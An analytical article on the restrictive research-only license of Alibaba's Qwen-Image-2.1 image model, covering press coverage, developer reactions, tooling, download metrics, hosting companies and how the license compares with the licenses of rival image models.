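Two reports from 21 September, the day after the release, differed sharply. TechNode's three-paragraph item used "open-sources" in its headline, listed the model's features and download sites, and cited Qwen's announcement, but did not mention the license. Cornelißen, writing for the German site KIberblick, used a headline that translates as "License beats benchmark" and described Qwen-Image-2.1 as a strong image model that readers aren't allowed to deploy.

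Cornelißen compared Qwen-Image-2.1 with two other recent Chinese models. StepFun had promised the weights of Step 5 Preview for 15 October, but its Hugging Face page had no weights or license yet. Cornelißen considered China Telecom's Xing4.0 the most useful of the three to the site's readers because its weights were available under Apache 2.0, although it had received the least attention. Xing4.0 generates text and code, so it can't replace an image model.

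gen-ai.news mentioned the restriction in the last sentence of its release-day summary. Developpez.com put the change of license in its headline, after the model's size, architecture and transparency feature.

Other outlets focused on what the model could do. The headline and summary of Martindale's article for Tom's Hardware call the model an "open-weight contender" and cover its benchmark results and the hardware it needs. Heise online, a German technology news site, promoted its article on Mastodon with the hashtag #OpenSource.

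杨's October report on the Pro and Turbo APIs could easily mislead a business. Its summary includes a Chinese phrase meaning "open-source weights". In the text, 杨 recommends the APIs for design and online retail and, in the same paragraph, announces the release of Turbo's weights without mentioning that the license bars such businesses from using them commercially.

| Report | Date in 2026 | Term for the release | Mentions the license? |
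|---|---|---|---|
| gen-ai.news | 20 September | Open-weight | Yes, in the summary |
| TechNode | 21 September | Open-source | No |
| Cornelißen | 21 September | Strong model that readers may not deploy | Yes, as the main point |
| Heise online, Mastodon post | 22 September | #OpenSource | No |
| Martindale, headline and summary | 23 September | Open-weight | No |
| Developpez.com | September | Open-weight | Yes, in the headline |
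| 杨 | 11 October | Open-source weights | No |

Seven reports are too few to show how most of the press covered the release. The three that use "open source" may be following common usage, since Chinese technology companies and journalists often use 开源 ("open source") for any model with downloadable weights. TechNode, which covers China's technology industry in English, also used "open-sources" that day in headlines about coding tools from Zhipu and MiniMax. Readers could not tell from its headlines whether the three products had the same license terms.

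A year earlier, the license had been a selling point. In VentureBeat's *Qwen Image is a powerful open source new AI image generator*, the reporter tried the first Qwen-Image and found it no better than Midjourney at rendering text and following instructions. But any company or hosting provider could use Qwen-Image for free, while Midjourney, an American service, required a subscription after a few free images.

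### What developers said

Few dated comments from individual developers about the Qwen-Image-2.1 license are on record. Unsloth's page for its compressed copy had one discussion thread around 22 September, and Qwen's Turbo page had five on 11 October. The abenzerps page for compressed Turbo files had 50 threads by 5 November. People use these threads to report bugs and request features as well as to complain, so the totals don't show how many objected to the license.

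Cornelißen makes the clearest objection, pointing out that teams that relied on Qwen-Image as their free image model can't simply upgrade to the new version. Developers had raised related complaints about Qwen's language models. Some asked why Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was not released under Apache 2.0, and radames asked how to get a commercial license for Qwen2.5-VL. These comments show that some Qwen users cared about licensing before September, but they don't show how many minded the change to the image model. The Qwen team does not appear to have publicly answered criticism of the image license.

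The main argument for the license is that restricted weights are better than none. A programmer argued this in mid-2025, after Qwen presented an image model without releasing its weights. The programmer wrote that if Qwen was worried about recovering its costs, it could follow Black Forest Labs, the German developer of the FLUX models. That company had just released an editing model that researchers and individuals could download for free, while startups paid what the programmer considered a reasonable price for commercial use.

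Alibaba's 2026 license resembles that proposal but differs in two ways. Alibaba has not published a price, so a startup can't tell whether it is reasonable. The license also doesn't clearly cover individuals who make pictures for fun.

In practice, hobbyists probably lose little, because Alibaba has no obvious reason to pursue people for making personal images. The change could still affect them indirectly, since they depend on LoRAs and other add-ons that other people make. LoRA makers who want to earn money from their work or have businesses use it have a reason to build on an older Qwen model instead.

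### Tools and altered versions

The license did not noticeably delay support from software developers. By 22 September, two days after the release, Unsloth listed ComfyUI and stable-diffusion.cpp, which runs image models on ordinary computers, as programs that could also run its compressed files. The first Qwen-Image had worked in ComfyUI after one day, and ComfyUI Wiki's *Qwen-Image gets native support in ComfyUI* covered that support on 5 August 2025.

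The license gave software developers little reason not to support Qwen-Image-2.1. A program such as ComfyUI contains the code for running a model but not the weights, which users download separately, so its developers can support a research-only model without giving anyone commercial rights to it. A design studio that uses Qwen-Image-2.1 in ComfyUI still needs Alibaba's permission for client work, although it doesn't need permission for the older Qwen models in the same menu.

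Unsloth tested how much compression affected each part of the model and stored the most important layers at higher precision. abenzerps offers Turbo in several formats, including one for Apple computers and a 4-bit format for recent Nvidia cards. At 4 bits per parameter, the generator is about 3.5 gigabytes plus some overhead.

The older Qwen-Image models have more add-ons, partly because people have had longer to make them. ComfyUI Wiki's *Qwen-Image Family* lists the original model and its editing and layered versions, along with LoRAs and ControlNets from outside developers. A ControlNet guides a picture's composition using a sketch, a pose or a depth map. Qwen-Image-2.1 had been out for less than three months by early December, and LoRAs for the first Qwen-Image don't work with it, so add-on makers had to start again. Having fewer add-ons for Qwen-Image-2.1 would not by itself show that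 the license had deterred them.

A developer has converted Nvidia's four-step version of the first Qwen-Image for Apple computers and published it as *Qwen Image Flash bf16*. The files are under Nvidia's Open Model License, which permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. Anyone who redistributes them must include Nvidia's agreement and a notice.

If three developers have worked on a model in turn, a business can use the result without asking any of them for permission. It could not do this with an altered version of Qwen-Image-2.1.

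### What likes and downloads measure

Unsloth's copy of the base model had 19 likes two days after the release. The abenzerps page had more than eleven times as many likes as Qwen's Turbo page, which is odd for a third party's compressed files. Some of the gap is due to timing, since the abenzerps count dates from nearly four weeks after Turbo's release and Qwen's from two days after it. The smaller files might explain more of it, but promotion outside Hugging Face could also have raised the abenzerps count. That count is weak evidence of how many people use Turbo.

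A registered Hugging Face user can like a model with one click, and the like stays until the user removes it. Older models have therefore had more time to collect likes. Comparing the like counts of a two-day-old model and Qwen-Image, released in August 2025, would mostly measure the difference in their ages.

Hugging Face counts downloads by requests for certain files in a model's repository, so the total doesn't show how many people use the model. A research group that starts ten rented computers every day for 30 days, and fetches the model on each one, adds 300 downloads. An advertising agency that downloads the model once and copies it to 50 office computers adds one. The count also leaves out people who get the weights from ModelScope, a Chinese site where Qwen also published them.

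Neither count separates research from business use. A high count for Qwen-Image-2.1 could come from students, companies testing it lawfully or studios ignoring the license, while a low one could still include several large customers with commercial licenses. Measuring the license's effect on businesses would require knowing how many asked Hangzhou Tongyi Laboratory for permission, how many received it and how many chose another model instead. Alibaba does not appear to have published such figures.

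### Hosting companies

Several companies have built services on the older models. Qubrid, which sells access to AI models, offers the first Qwen-Image and lists "fully open for commercial use" among the model's strengths. Nvidia also describes its hosted Qwen-Image as ready for commercial use. Trial users must accept Nvidia's service terms, and Nvidia's own license governs use of the model, even though Qwen released the weights under Apache 2.0.

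PixVerse, which makes AI video tools, names Qwen-Image and Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 in a notice about the models its project uses or refers to. In the notice, the company thanks the Qwen team, cites the Apache 2.0 license and states that Qwen has not endorsed the project. A notice like this would not be enough for commercial use of Qwen-Image-2.1.

There is no similar evidence of outside companies selling Qwen-Image-2.1. On 11 October, Qwen's Turbo page on Hugging Face linked to a software library, two online notebook services and two desktop apps, but to no hosting company. Hugging Face generates these links automatically, and Turbo was two days old, so a host could have added it later. A company could also offer the model on its own website without appearing on Hugging Face.

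If hosts did stay away, the license would be a likely reason, but not the only possible one. Alibaba opened its own API within days of releasing Turbo, and a host may not want to compete with Alibaba on price. Some hosts may also have agreements that they don't advertise.

Hosting companies sometimes tell customers not to worry about licenses. *Open Source Image Models* (2026), a guide from invideo, which sells AI video and image tools, says that all the models it covers run inside invideo's product, "where the weights question is moot." The question is moot for customers only if the host has the necessary rights.

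### Licenses of rival image models

The invideo guide advises readers to check the license of each checkpoint, or saved set of weights, instead of relying on the name of the model family. It came out on 7 August, six weeks before Qwen-Image-2.1. Among Qwen's image models, it describes only those released up to December 2025 as Apache 2.0. ComfyUI Wiki's page on the Qwen-Image family has "Apache-2.0" in its title, which readers could wrongly apply to the September release.

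The advice is useful for FLUX.2, from Black Forest Labs, because its versions have different licenses. According to invideo, the 4-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 [klein] is licensed under Apache 2.0, while the licenses for the 9-billion-parameter version and the larger FLUX.2 [dev] don't allow companies to deploy the model commercially. A business can build the smaller [klein] into a paid product without asking permission. It is one of the closest substitutes for Qwen-Image-2.1 because it also generates and edits pictures in one model and runs on a gaming card.

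The license for the two restricted FLUX models is more permissive than Qwen-Image-2.1's in one respect, because it allows commercial use of the pictures they generate. Black Forest Labs also sells commercial licenses through its website, so a small company can see the price without negotiating.

Ideogram 4 could cause the same confusion between code and weight licenses as Qwen2.5-VL did in 2025. According to invideo, its code is licensed under Apache 2.0, but its weights are limited to non-commercial use, and users must accept terms before downloading them. Another recent model, Krea K2, has a license that invideo calls permissive but advises readers to verify.

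Tencent, a Chinese internet company, does not license HunyuanImage 3.0 for use in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, even for research. Elsewhere, companies may use it commercially unless their products had more than 100 million monthly active users when Tencent released the model. Users may not train other AI models on pictures it generates.

The two Chinese licenses therefore exclude different people. A freelance designer in Toronto can sell pictures made with Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 but not with Qwen-Image-2.1. A university researcher in Lisbon can study Qwen-Image-2.1 but has no license for HunyuanImage 3.0. Tencent also forbids using or displaying its model's output in the excluded places, so the Toronto designer could not safely use HunyuanImage 3.0 for a poster commission from Paris.

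HunyuanImage 3.0 is also much harder to run than Qwen-Image-2.1, which can run on a home computer. It has 80 billion parameters, which take up about 160 gigabytes at 16 bits each. It uses only about 13 billion of them at a time, which reduces computation, but the rest normally have to stay in memory, so a freelancer would probably have to rent a server.

Stable Diffusion 3.5, an older model from the British company Stability AI, is free for commercial use by individuals and companies with less than $1 million in annual revenue, which would include almost every freelancer. Those with more revenue need a paid license.

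| Model | Commercial use of the weights |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1 and Turbo | Separate license for everyone |
| Earlier Qwen-Image models with public weights | Free |
| Z-Image | Free |
| FLUX.2 [klein], 4 billion parameters | Free |
| FLUX.2 [klein], 9 billion parameters, and FLUX.2 [dev] | Separate license to deploy the model; pictures may be used commercially |
| Ideogram 4 | Not allowed under the public license |
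| Krea K2 | Permissive, according to invideo, which advises checking |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Free for most companies outside the EU, the UK and South Korea |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Free below $1 million in annual revenue |

Businesses that can't or won't get a license from Alibaba have several other models to choose from. The table doesn't compare their quality or features. A business that needs transparent backgrounds or ten reference images may find that none of the free models can replace Qwen-Image-2.1 without extra software.

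### Whether Alibaba has changed the terms

Qwen's Turbo page still had the research tag on 11 October, and Alibaba does not appear to have announced a change since. The abenzerps copy had the same tag on 5 November, but that is weak evidence of Alibaba's current terms, because the uploader sets a copy's tag and may not update it. Anyone who plans to use the model in December or later can check the license file and its history on Hugging Face, where the 2024 replacement of QVQ's license is still visible.

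Public pressure has changed an image model's license before. In June 2024, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium under a license that required commercial users to pay. Civitai, a large website for sharing image models and LoRAs, temporarily banned everything based on the model because the license terms were unclear. On 5 July, less than a month after the release, Stability AI introduced the license with the $1 million limit and applied it to the model.

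Users had also complained that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew badly deformed bodies, so the license was not the only reason for the backlash. Stability AI depended heavily on outside developers to keep its models popular. Alibaba can promote its image models through its own cloud and shopping businesses, so it may feel less pressure to back down.
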